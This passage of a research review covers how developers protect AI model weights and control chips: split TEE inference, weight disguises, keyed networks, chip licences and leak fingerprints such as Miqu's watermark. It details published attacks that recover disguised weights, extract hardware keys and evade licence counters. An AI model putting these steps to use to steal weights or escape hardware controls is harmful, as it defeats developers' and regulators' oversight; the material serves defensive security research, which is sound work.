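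Country-level accuracy is closer to what US lawmakers want. The Chip Security Act aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

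The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) quotes the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and notes that Commerce may choose among several mechanisms, including location pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an audit could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive.

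Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the pings are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

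The bill is not yet law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that it would go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other chip measures. Beijing denounced the plan, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to attach all three measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not released the final text by 4 December.

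If the Act passes and Commerce chooses pings, chip makers will have to build a location signal. A key broker might also use that signal if the chip makers give developers access to it. If Commerce chooses audits instead, a broker will have at most a record of where a chip was at its last inspection.

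## Models split between a protected and an ordinary processor on the user's device

A modern server can run a whole language model inside a TEE, but most phones and laptops cannot. Developers put models on these devices anyway, sometimes as readable files. Google's Chrome browser, for example, can store a small language model called Gemini Nano on the user's computer. An anonymous user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face took the weights from a test version of the browser and posted them as *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*. According to that page, the weights are in a file called weights.bin in an ordinary Windows folder, and they also run in MediaPipe, a separate toolkit. The uploader apparently did not have to bypass any protection, which anyone with that version of Chrome could check by opening the folder. *Gemini Nano*, a project on GitHub, links to the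 copy and aims to run the model outside the browser.

iPhone apps can have the same problem. Securing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* explains that Apple's Core ML software lets app makers ship a model encrypted or unencrypted, and that anyone can take an unencrypted one out of the app's files. An encrypted one is still exposed in memory while it runs, unless the phone uses a TEE.

### What stays inside and what goes outside

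Many phones have a TEE called Arm TrustZone, and some PCs have Intel's older SGX. These TEEs are slow, cannot protect work on the GPU, and often have only about 128 megabytes of protected memory, whereas a model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model inside a TEE can be up to 50 times slower. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) proposes a way to protect language models with TrustZone despite these limits, but the usual approach is to run a small part of the model in the TEE and the rest on the GPU, where the device's owner can see it.

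A model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its result to the next. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the designs published between 2018 and 2023 and picked one to represent each way of splitting:

- DarkneTZ protects the deepest layers, those nearest the output. In the test this was only the last layer.
- Serdab protects the shallowest layers, here the first four.
- Magnitude protects the 1% of weights with the largest values.
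- SOTER protects a random 20% of the intermediate layers and multiplies the others by a secret number.
- ShadowNet protects only the simple steps between the large matrix multiplications, and disguises all the matrices it sends outside.

These schemes assume that the device's owner lets the software run as designed but reads everything outside the TEE. This assumption excludes attacks on the TEE itself, such as those on server chips described earlier, so the results are a best case. Designers accept that the owner can query the model and see its answers. They aim for the exposed part to give the owner no further help, which would make a split model as safe as one entirely inside a TEE.

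### Zhang and colleagues' test of five splits

Earlier tests had mostly assumed an attacker who started from nothing. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs the public pretrained models that anyone can download. Companies commonly build a private model by fine-tuning one of these, so the attacker can do the following:

1. Identify the public model and download it.
2. Replace its weights with the private model's exposed weights wherever the two correspond. For ShadowNet, the attacker first uses the public model to undo the disguise.
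3. Ask the private model to label some examples, fewer than 1% as many as its developer trained it on, and train the patched-up copy on the answers.

The experiments covered three image classifiers and four datasets, and compared the copy's accuracy with the accuracy the same attacker achieved against a fully protected model. They also tested membership inference, in which the attacker guesses whether a particular picture was in the private training data.

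| What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to full protection | Accuracy of membership inference, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| Steps between disguised matrices (ShadowNet) | 4.28× | 1.39× |
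| Private slices (TEESlice, the proposed repair) | 1.23× | 1.00× |
| Everything | 1.00× | 1.00× |

None of the five older designs came close to full protection, and ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection. For a ResNet18 model that sorts pictures into ten classes, an attacker's copy was right 95.9% of the time with no protection, 87.6% with DarkneTZ and 19.9% with full protection.

Protecting more layers helps, but a designer cannot know in advance how many are enough. To match full protection against theft, the four adjustable designs had to run between 82% and 95% of the calculations in the TEE on average, which removes most of the reason for splitting the model. The share needed also varied from case to case. When protecting AlexNet's deep layers, 39% was enough for two datasets, but the other two required 100%.

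Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the developer fine-tuning the whole model on private data before dividing it. By then, private information has spread through all the layers. *SecureInfer* (2025) makes the related point that sensitive information is mixed throughout a language model, so neither a layer's depth nor a weight's size reliably shows what needs protecting.

### TEESlice: divide first, then train

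Zhang and colleagues' fix, TEESlice, reverses the order. The developer takes a public model, keeps its weights fixed, and adds small new pieces, called slices, that connect its layers. The developer trains only the slices on the private data, then repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains the rest for as long as accuracy holds up. The slices run in the TEE, while the GPU runs the public model's matrix multiplications because those weights are not secret.

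The values that pass between the two could still reveal what the slices do, so the TEE hides them. If h is the list of numbers it wants the GPU to process, it adds a list of random numbers, r, and sends the sum. A matrix multiplication g has the property

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

so the TEE gets the right answer by subtracting g(r), which it or the developer can calculate in advance. (The full version works with whole numbers and remainders.) This is secure only if the TEE uses each r once. If it uses the same r for h₁ and h₂, the owner can subtract one message from the other and learn h₁ − h₂. Preparing the random numbers in advance saves time but tempts designers to reuse them, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) deals with weaknesses in designs of this kind.

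TEESlice needed to run only about 5% of the model's calculations in the TEE. On a PC with SGX, a ResNet18 model processed 64 pictures a second with TEESlice, compared with 8 when fully protected and 289 when unprotected. The average relative loss of accuracy was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which gained from the larger public model.

The method depends on a public model that performs most of the computation. A company that has adapted such a model for its customers can use the method, but a developer that has trained a large model from scratch and wants to keep all of it private cannot, because it has no public part to send to the GPU.

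### Disguising a matrix by scaling and swapping

The alternative is to send private weights outside in disguise. Take a layer with the matrix W, and let the TEE multiply its first column by 2 and its second by 10, then swap the two. The owner sees only W′:

```
W  =  3  1          W′  =  10   6
      2  4                 40   4
```

For the input x = (1, 2), the correct result is xW = (1×3 + 2×2, 1×1 + 2×4) = (7, 9). The device computes this result as follows.

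1. The GPU calculates xW′ = (1×10 + 2×40, 1×6 + 2×4) = (90, 14).
2. The TEE swaps the results back, to (14, 90).
3. The TEE divides the first by 2 and the second by 10, which gives (7, 9).

This saves no computation on a matrix this small. But with 768 rows and columns, as in the language model BERT-Base, the GPU does 589,824 multiplications for each input and the TEE does 768 divisions. The TEE has to keep the corrected results secret, because an owner who knew x and xW for enough different inputs could solve for W. Designs of this type therefore also hide x with random numbers, as TEESlice does.

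### Matching columns with a public model

Scaling changes a column's length and swapping changes its position, but neither changes its direction. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) presents an attack called ArrowMatch that uses this to undo such disguises.

Suppose the developer made W by fine-tuning a public model whose matrix has the columns (3.1, 1.9) and (0.9, 4.1). The attacker compares each exposed column with each public one, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way:

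| Exposed column | Public (3.1, 1.9) | Public (0.9, 4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 40) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (6, 4) | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The exposed columns are evidently in the wrong order. The attacker swaps them and shrinks each to the length of the matching public column, which gives (3.03, 2.02) and (1.02, 4.07), close to the private columns (3, 2) and (1, 4). A little training on the model's own answers then corrects the lengths.

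Real matrices have hundreds of columns, each with hundreds of entries. They are easier to match than this one because unrelated columns in that many dimensions are almost at right angles. Wang and colleagues measured the difference in direction between two columns as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. On average, a fine-tuned column differed from its public original by 0.0006 and from the next most similar public column by 0.80.

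One attack was tested against five published methods of disguising weights, on BERT-Base, two sizes of GPT-2 and an image model, using labelled data amounting to less than 1% of the training set. It restored the original order of more than 99% of the weight columns. The resulting copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from a fully protected model, compared with 1.70 times for copies made from an unprotected one. Earlier tests had made the disguises look secure because they trained a copy directly from the disguised weights, which works worse than ignoring those weights and starting from the public model.

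### ArrowCloak and the two attacks on it

Adding a random number to every entry in the matrix would hide the columns' directions, but to correct the result the TEE would have to multiply the input by an equally large random matrix, which takes as much computation as the original calculation. Wang and colleagues' own defence, ArrowCloak, is a compromise that needs less computation. It scales each column as before, then adds some multiple of a single secret vector, v.

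In the example, suppose v = (4, 6) and the TEE adds 3v to the first scaled column and v to the second. The columns become (18, 22) and (14, 46), which point in new directions. Without the swap, the GPU returns 62 and 106. The TEE calculates x·v = 16 once, subtracts 3 × 16 from the first result and 16 from the second, and gets 14 and 90, as before.

ArrowCloak cut ArrowMatch's advantage over full protection to 10%. With ArrowCloak, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) took 6.4 seconds per input, compared with 23.3 seconds when run entirely in SGX. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights amounts to Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers consider hard enough to build encryption on.

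In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues rejected that argument and broke the scheme in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. To claim that a disguise is as hard to undo as Learning with Errors is to solve, a designer must prove that anyone who can undo the disguise could also solve that problem. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation in a form similar to Learning with Errors, and they made a scaling error in doing so.

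The ArrowRevelio attack works because ArrowCloak adds multiples of the same vector v to every column. The attack finds the direction that the exposed columns share most strongly, which is approximately the direction of v, and removes it from both the exposed and the public columns. A 768-dimensional column still has 767 dimensions left, which is enough for the attacker to match exposed columns to public ones again. The attacker then estimates how much of v the TEE added to each column and how much it scaled the column, and reverses both.

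ArrowRevelio needs the public model and the disguised weights, but it works without querying the private model or doing further training. It matched at least 99.92% of the columns in six tests. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding combinations of many secret vectors, on a BERT-Base model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. With 64 vectors, the copy agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, it agreed 48% of the time, no better than chance, although the attack still matched nearly all the columns. But each vector adds to the TEE's work, so using 512 loses much of the speed that splitting the model was meant to provide.

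A month later, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

W′ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few scattered entries, L adds multiples of a few secret vectors, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. Several of these schemes change their secrets regularly so that an attacker cannot learn from repeated observation. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, exploits these changes by collecting four disguised versions of the same matrix, matching their columns, and separating L, which changes from one version to the next, from W, which does not. Comparing the result with the public model then reveals the original column order and approximate scale, and a little training corrects the remaining errors.

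Collapse attacked five of the schemes, and the full formula, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Copies of unprotected models averaged 91.1% accuracy, and copies made without any exposed weights averaged 62.5%. Collapse's copies averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% against every disguise. One of the five schemes was LoRO, for which *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) had reported a relative stealing accuracy of only 0.94, at 1.49 times the normal running time.

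Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns with other columns and rows with other rows. Collapse then averaged 62.2%, about the same as without the exposed weights, and the disguise took no more time than ArrowCloak. But they did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general. ArrowCloak had also passed its designers' test, and was broken after about a year. *SLIM*, a paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues that proposes another defence, describes existing schemes as either slow with security guarantees or fast but insecure.

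All these attacks use a public ancestor of the private model at some stage. Wang and colleagues accept that simpler disguises may be good enough for a model trained from scratch, since the attacker then has no public ancestor to compare the columns with. None of these studies tested that case, which matters most for keeping control of a dangerous model. When a private model has a public ancestor, the device's owner can already download most of its general abilities, and the disguise protects only what the fine-tuning added.

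### Imitation from outputs

Even a perfectly disguised model can be distilled, meaning that someone can train another model on its answers. Wang and colleagues say that schemes of this kind do not aim to prevent distillation, since it can also happen to a model on the developer's own server. A model with full protection, the standard in all these tests, can therefore still be copied this way.

The 62.5% average from Zhou and colleagues is a current measure of how well imitation works with little training data. Their imitator fine-tuned the public model on no more than 1% of the usual training data, without using the private weights. Some results were barely better than guessing, such as BERT-Base's 58% on a sentiment task with two possible answers, where the original scored 93%. A better public model can narrow the gap. On MNLI, a test with three possible answers about whether one sentence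 follows from another, imitation reached 46% with BERT-Base (the original scored 85%), 66% with the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 (original 84%) and 72% with the 1.5-billion-weight version (original 91%). On the other two language tasks, however, the smaller Qwen did slightly worse than BERT-Base.

The 1% limit is an assumption about the attacker, and it suits a hosted model better than one on a phone. For the sentiment task, the limit is about 670 sentences, but an owner whose device labels one sentence a second could privately label all 67,000 in under 19 hours. More labels generally bring an imitation closer to the original. These figures come from small models with a fixed set of answers, so they are a poor guide to how well someone could imitate a large general-purpose model.

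As on a server, the TEE could run a filter or limit the number of questions. A low limit would slow imitation, but it would also restrict customers who have paid for unlimited use. The filter would keep blocked answers out of the imitator's training data, but the imitation itself would have no filter, and its owner could run and fine-tune it without a TEE.

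## Inference locked to a chip: keyed networks and licensed hardware

A split model hides some of its weights from the device's owner. A developer can instead train the network to compute correctly only when the chip applies a short key, then publish the whole file and hide only the key inside the chip. Anyone who copies the file to a different machine gets wrong answers. Other proposals leave the model unchanged and modify the chip so that it stops working unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing its licence.

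### A network trained around a secret key

Chip designers use logic locking against piracy, building key bits into a circuit so that it works properly only when someone supplies the right ones. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks. With its design, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), a developer can post the weights on a public model-sharing site, because the model works properly only on chips that contain the key, and only authorised customers have those chips. The attacker has the complete file, and perhaps some of the training data, but cannot read the key out of a chip.

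A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, b. Many networks next apply a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. HPNN gives selected neurons a key bit K, either 0 or 1, which determines whether the chip flips the sign of the sum first:

z = (−1)^K (w·x + b)

output = max(z, 0)

Suppose the right key bit is 0 and a neuron's sum is 3. With the right key, the neuron outputs 3. With the wrong key, the chip changes the sum to −3, and ReLU turns that into 0. If the sum is −3, the right key gives 0 and the wrong key gives 3.

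The developer picks the key before training, and training fits the weights to it. Where a locked neuron's key bit is 1, its weights produce a sum with the opposite sign from the one the network needs, and the chip corrects the sign by flipping it. An ordinary chip never flips signs, which is equivalent to using an all-zero key. If the real key is random, about half the locked neurons' sums will have the wrong sign.

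*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), which proposes a rival scheme, points out that HPNN is hard to apply to an existing network because it requires special training. Each published file also works with only one key, so every customer's chip must share that key, which carries the same risk as giving every customer the same decryption key.

### Accuracy with the wrong key

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that unauthorised use cut accuracy by 73.22% to 80.17%, depending on the network and dataset. Li, Zhao and colleagues got more mixed results in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They locked four image classifiers in the HPNN style, measured the average accuracy with 16 random wrong keys, and attacked each lock. The last two columns give the time they needed to recover the whole key and the number of inputs they sent to a working copy of the model.

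| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Time to recover the key | Inputs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 0.35 seconds | 444 |
| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 6.5 seconds | 1,166 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 10 seconds | 1,464 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 21 minutes | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 1 hour 52 minutes | 95,808 |

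The lock ruined the two small networks when the key was long enough. It did almost nothing to the ResNet and the vision transformer, so a thief could have used either file without the key. A 196-bit key affects only 196 neurons, and these larger networks have many more. Chakraborty and colleagues may have seen larger drops because they locked a larger share of the neurons.

### Working out the key from the chip's answers

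The attack assumes someone who has the public file and can send inputs to a licensed chip, as any paying customer can. It requires no training data. To find one key bit, the attacker does the following:

1. Using the weights in the file, search for an input that makes the locked neuron's sum exactly 0.
2. Change the input slightly, so that this neuron's sum rises to 0.01 while the other sums in the same layer stay as they were.
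3. Send both inputs to the licensed chip and compare the answers.

If the key bit is 0, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.01 and the chip's answer shifts a little. If the bit is 1, the chip flips 0.01 to −0.01, ReLU turns that into 0, and the answer stays the same. The attacker works through the network one layer at a time, because the sums in each layer depend on the key bits in the layers before it. On the simple network with a 128-bit key, this method needed fewer than four inputs per bit.

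Step 2 is impossible in some layers, such as those with more neurons than an earlier layer. For these, Li and colleagues replaced each unknown bit with a number between −1 and 1. They kept the weights fixed and trained these numbers until the copy's outputs matched the chip's. They then checked the result against the next layer and corrected the least certain bits. The full attack recovered every bit in all 12 tests, using one workstation with one graphics card.

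They conclude that HPNN-style locks are insecure, along with every variant they could foresee, such as locking single weights or using multiplication instead of a sign flip. But their demonstration depends on the attacker seeing the model's numerical outputs, not just its final choice, and on the networks all using ReLU, whose sharp corner at 0 makes the test in step 3 work.

A thief without a licensed chip can try to fine-tune the model to work without one. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that HPNN withstood this, and Li and colleagues accept that fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computing than training a new model. But fine-tuning is a major threat to models that are only partly encrypted, according to SCCH (2024), a research centre that binds industrial models to particular machines.

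### Keys taken from the chip itself

HPNN assumes that the device has a safe place to store the key. *RBNN* (2021), a scheme for small connected devices, notes that cheaper phones are unlikely to have one and takes the key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead. A PUF measures tiny manufacturing differences, such as which memory cells start up as 1 when the power comes on. A chip gives the same number each time, and a manufacturer cannot in practice make a second chip that matches it.

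A strong key does not protect a model if the scrambling is weak. Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, broke a scheme that protects a small digit-reading network with a PUF. The scheme groups the 512 columns of each weight matrix into pairs, and each of 256 key bits determines whether one pair is swapped. Its designers had reported that accuracy fell from 96.04% to 52.96% without the key. With a separate key for each of three layers, a thief trying to guess the keys would face 2^768 combinations.

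The attacker has the scrambled weights and 5,000 labelled images. Starting from a key of all zeros, the attacker tries both values of each bit and keeps the one that classifies more images correctly. One pass takes about 512 accuracy tests. In about seven minutes, the attack recovered 85% of the key bits on average and brought accuracy back to 93.47%, against 96.45% for the original. A new network trained on the same 5,000 images reached only 59%. Basak and colleagues used one key for all three layers, which made the attack easier, so the designers' version would take longer to break.

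Column swapping fails here because a nearly right key gives a nearly right model, which lets the attacker improve a guess one bit at a time. With a proper cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces noise, the same as any other wrong key.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) encrypts the weights with a proper cipher and derives the key from features of graphics processors already on sale. One feature is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to perform a fixed series of additions. This count gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys. It was also the same for two Nvidia cards built on the same chip design. A physically unclonable function (PUF) in the GPU's memory can supply a much longer key. Even then, the scheme protects only against someone who has the file but no authorised machine. Anyone who controls an authorised machine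 could take the same measurement, or copy the weights once the machine has decrypted them.

Clifford and colleagues also tested "soft locks", which let a model run anywhere but make it slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. They fine-tuned models to be accurate in a number format or at a level of pruning (setting some weights to 0 to reduce computation) that only certain chips handle efficiently. A thief can imitate the missing circuits in software, which slowed OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second. A thief who would otherwise have no model would probably accept that slowdown.

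Retraining can remove the penalty. At one pruning level, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy of two ResNet models, although the models did not fully recover at lower levels. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights undid much of the damage. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own.

### Keyed language models

Large language models are harder to lock because much of their structure is redundant. Llama 2 13B loses little performance without a quarter of its layers, according to earlier research cited in *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The team that broke HPNN tried HPNN-style locks on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and in most configurations a wrong key degraded the model only slightly.

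The LLA method targets outliers, the few unusually large values inside a language model that affect its output far more than the rest. In one 7-billion-weight Llama model, suppressing the six largest did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. The developer finds the neurons that produce these outliers in one block of the model and mixes their outputs so that each carries part of the effect. The chip then shuffles the outputs in groups of 16, in an order set by the key. The next weight matrix already contains the reverse shuffle, which cancels the chip's shuffle if the key is right. A wrong key scrambles the most important values.

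Wrong keys made all four models unusable in every configuration. LLA needs no retraining, and a 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1% to the computation. Li and colleagues attacked it by training a guess at the shuffle until the copy's answers matched the real model's. The attack put at most 86% of the neurons back in the right place when 256 were locked, and at most 38% when 8,192 were locked. When they locked models with HPNN-style sign flips instead of shuffles, the same kind of attack recovered the entire key of one model.

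These results are encouraging, but they come from LLA's designers, who allowed each attack two hours on one workstation. Someone stealing a valuable model could use far more time and computing power. The shuffling circuit is also only a design, since the team ran its tests on an ordinary Nvidia card.

The LLA paper acknowledges that an attacker with enough computing power could ignore the key and use the licensed chip's answers to train a replacement for the locked block. The block is a small part of the model. In the larger of the two standard Minitron models tested, the module that the key scrambles has two matrices of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, about 134 million in total, or less than 2% of the model.

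LLA's designers call it the first complete method for locking large generative models. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, published a month earlier, left language models to future work. The published evidence for keyed language models therefore comes mainly from simulations with models of up to 8 billion weights and includes no working chip.

### Chips that need a licence

A hardware maker can also restrict which models its devices run. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a device that checks a language model for a hidden watermark and blocks any model without it. This protects the device maker from unapproved models on its hardware, but does not protect the model's developer. Under proposals for licensed AI chips, a chip without a current licence would run no model at all.

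*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls these permits operating licences. It focuses mainly on export control. If a company obtained chips illegally or refused a legally required check, the chips could stop working. Each data centre AI chip would have a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date and, where the rules require it, the chip has a current licence specific to it. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) reports that an international body could also issue them, and could cut off an owner's access to AI training by refusing to renew.

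Such a scheme can work without a network connection, because the owner can carry the licence to the machine as a file. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists it among future mechanisms under the name offline licensing. A simple version has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique ID and the licensor's public key into the chip.
2. The licensor writes a licence containing the chip's ID, a serial number and a limit, and signs it with its private key.
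3. The owner loads the licence. Protected firmware on the chip checks the signature and the ID, and checks that the serial number is higher than that of the last licence it accepted.
4. The chip runs until it reaches the limit, and then stops until the owner loads a new licence.

The ID prevents the owner from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the serial number prevents the owner from loading an old licence again. The limit can be a date, which requires a trustworthy clock, as a software lease does. It can instead be a number of operations. If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and its licence covers 2.6 × 10^21, it can run at full load for

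2.6 × 10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days

At half load, the same licence lasts 60 days. A count therefore makes expiry harder for the licensor to predict than a date does, but it requires only a counter that the owner cannot reset.

An owner who wants to escape the licence is more likely to reset the counter, or disturb the power supply during the firmware's check, than to attack the signature, which is the strongest part. Commercial chips are typically not built to withstand well-funded physical attacks, so CNAS suggests starting with chips that visibly show when someone has tampered with them, which may be enough where inspectors can visit, and working towards chips that resist tampering. Theft of the licensor's private key would be worse than any attack on a single chip, because the thief could issue licences for every chip.

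### A lock on the model or a lock on the chip

Keyed networks and chip licences both involve a secret and a protected part of a chip, but they restrict different things.

| | Keyed network | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|
| What it binds | One model to the chips that have its key | A chip to whoever issues its licences |
| Copied weights on an ordinary GPU | Give poor answers, if the lock holds | Run normally |
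| Other models on the same chip | Run normally | Stop when the licence expires |
| Off switch after delivery | None, unless the chip can delete the key | The licensor refuses to renew |
| Customer removes the model's filter | The model still runs | The chip still runs |

A licence can't stop a stolen copy from running on an unlicensed chip. CNAS wants the mechanism mainly on data centre chips, with limited versions for consumer graphics cards only if those come under export control. A model with 8 billion weights fits on a good consumer card. A thief would need many powerful chips to run a much larger model, so licences could matter more there if most such chips had them.

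The licensor is usually the chip maker or a regulator, not the model's developer. A developer in dispute with a customer would have to persuade the licensor to refuse the next licence, and the customer would also lose every other model on those chips. A keyed network avoids that problem, but it gives the developer no further control over a customer who already has the right chip.

Neither method keeps a filter in place by itself. The key affects the model's arithmetic and the licence affects the chip, so a customer with both can still remove the software around the model, including the filter.

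### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal would control both the chip and the models on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device called a FlexHEG, which puts an AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles all data and instructions passing in and out. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work, which is mainly about letting rival states check each other's promises on AI.

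The guarantee processor's rules could require a licence only for some work, such as computations above a certain size. They could also require the device to encrypt a model's weights before the weights leave it, so that only certain other FlexHEG devices can decrypt them. Those devices could then run the model only with the required safeguards. This would bind a filter to the weights, as the Weight Custody Manifest aims to do, on hardware designed to resist tampering by the customer as well. Because the memory is inside the enclosure, an attacker would have to open the enclosure before slipping a circuit board under a memory module, as in TEE.fail and DDRop. Any attempt to open it would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

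Petrie and colleagues suggest that a country with a leading model could use these devices to give another country private access that it cannot later revoke. The developer would give up the ability to shut off access but keep the safeguards. That promise would be hard to keep because the guarantee processor could block the chip unless its owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Whoever signs the updates could withhold the next one, which would have the same effect as refusing a licence. Depending on the configuration, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the rules, so whether access is irrevocable would depend on who controls the updates and what the rules allow them to do.

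Many of the parts needed for licensed hardware already exist. CNAS notes that iPhones block unauthorised apps, that Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres, and that some commercial hardware already uses operating licences. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, confidential computing did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips now support this.

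The CNAS security module and FlexHEG both remain proposals as complete systems. In 2024 CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers changes to firmware and software, parts added to existing chips, and new circuits in future ones. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules.

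## Tracing a leaked copy: the Mistral "Miqu" leak and model fingerprints

A fingerprint helps a developer recognise a copied model but, unlike a chip lock, does not stop it from running. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online with a watermark, a fingerprint that the developer had planted. Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked the model, but no public evidence shows that the company learned this from the watermark.

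### What Mistral confirmed about Miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to it on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the model's score on one test, EQ-Bench, came close to that of GPT-4, then the leading model.

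Users soon suspected, without a watermark to go by, that the model was Mistral's. Miqu Dev had written that it used Mistral's prompt format, the layout in which software passes text to a model. The name "Miqu" looked like an abbreviation of "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the model slightly less accurate. Second State (2024), a software company, reproduced a post by a user who had measured a score just below that of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its API. Some users thought Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, while others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

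Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, answered on 31 January in a post on X. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had retrained this model from Meta's openly available Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Mensch did not describe the watermark, name the customer or explain how Mistral had found the source. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported his statement without explaining further. If only a few customers had the model, Mistral could have found the source from download records or by asking them. The watermark may have been the same in every copy, in which case Mistral could not have used it to identify the customer.

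### Marks written into the weights

*DeepMarks* (2018) describes a way to give each user's copy its own binary code, written into the weights. A simple version works as follows. For each bit of the code, the developer chooses N weights and a secret pattern s, which assigns +1 or −1 to each of them. To write a 1, the developer adds a tiny amount, ε, to the weights marked +1 and subtracts it from those marked −1. To write a 0, it does the opposite. It later reads the bit by calculating

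S = Σ s_i w_i

In an unmarked model, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If the weights are typically about 0.02 in size and N is one million, S will usually lie within about 20 of zero. With an ε of 0.0002, a hundredth of a typical weight, the mark moves S by Nε = 200, up for a 1 and down for a 0, so the developer is very unlikely to misread the bit. A 64-bit code written this way changes 64 million weights, less than 0.1% of a model the size of Miqu. Quantising the copy does little harm to the code because the rounding errors are unrelated to the secret pattern and also mostly cancel.

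The developer needs the model file to read such a code. Anyone could download Miqu, so Mistral could have checked it for one. If a leaker runs the model behind an API instead, the developer can only send prompts and look at the answers.

### Secret prompts with set answers

A developer can plant a mark in a model that shows up in the model's answers. For example, it could train one customer's copy to respond to a meaningless string of characters with the words "copper lantern". If a suspicious service responds to the string the same way, it is probably running that customer's copy.

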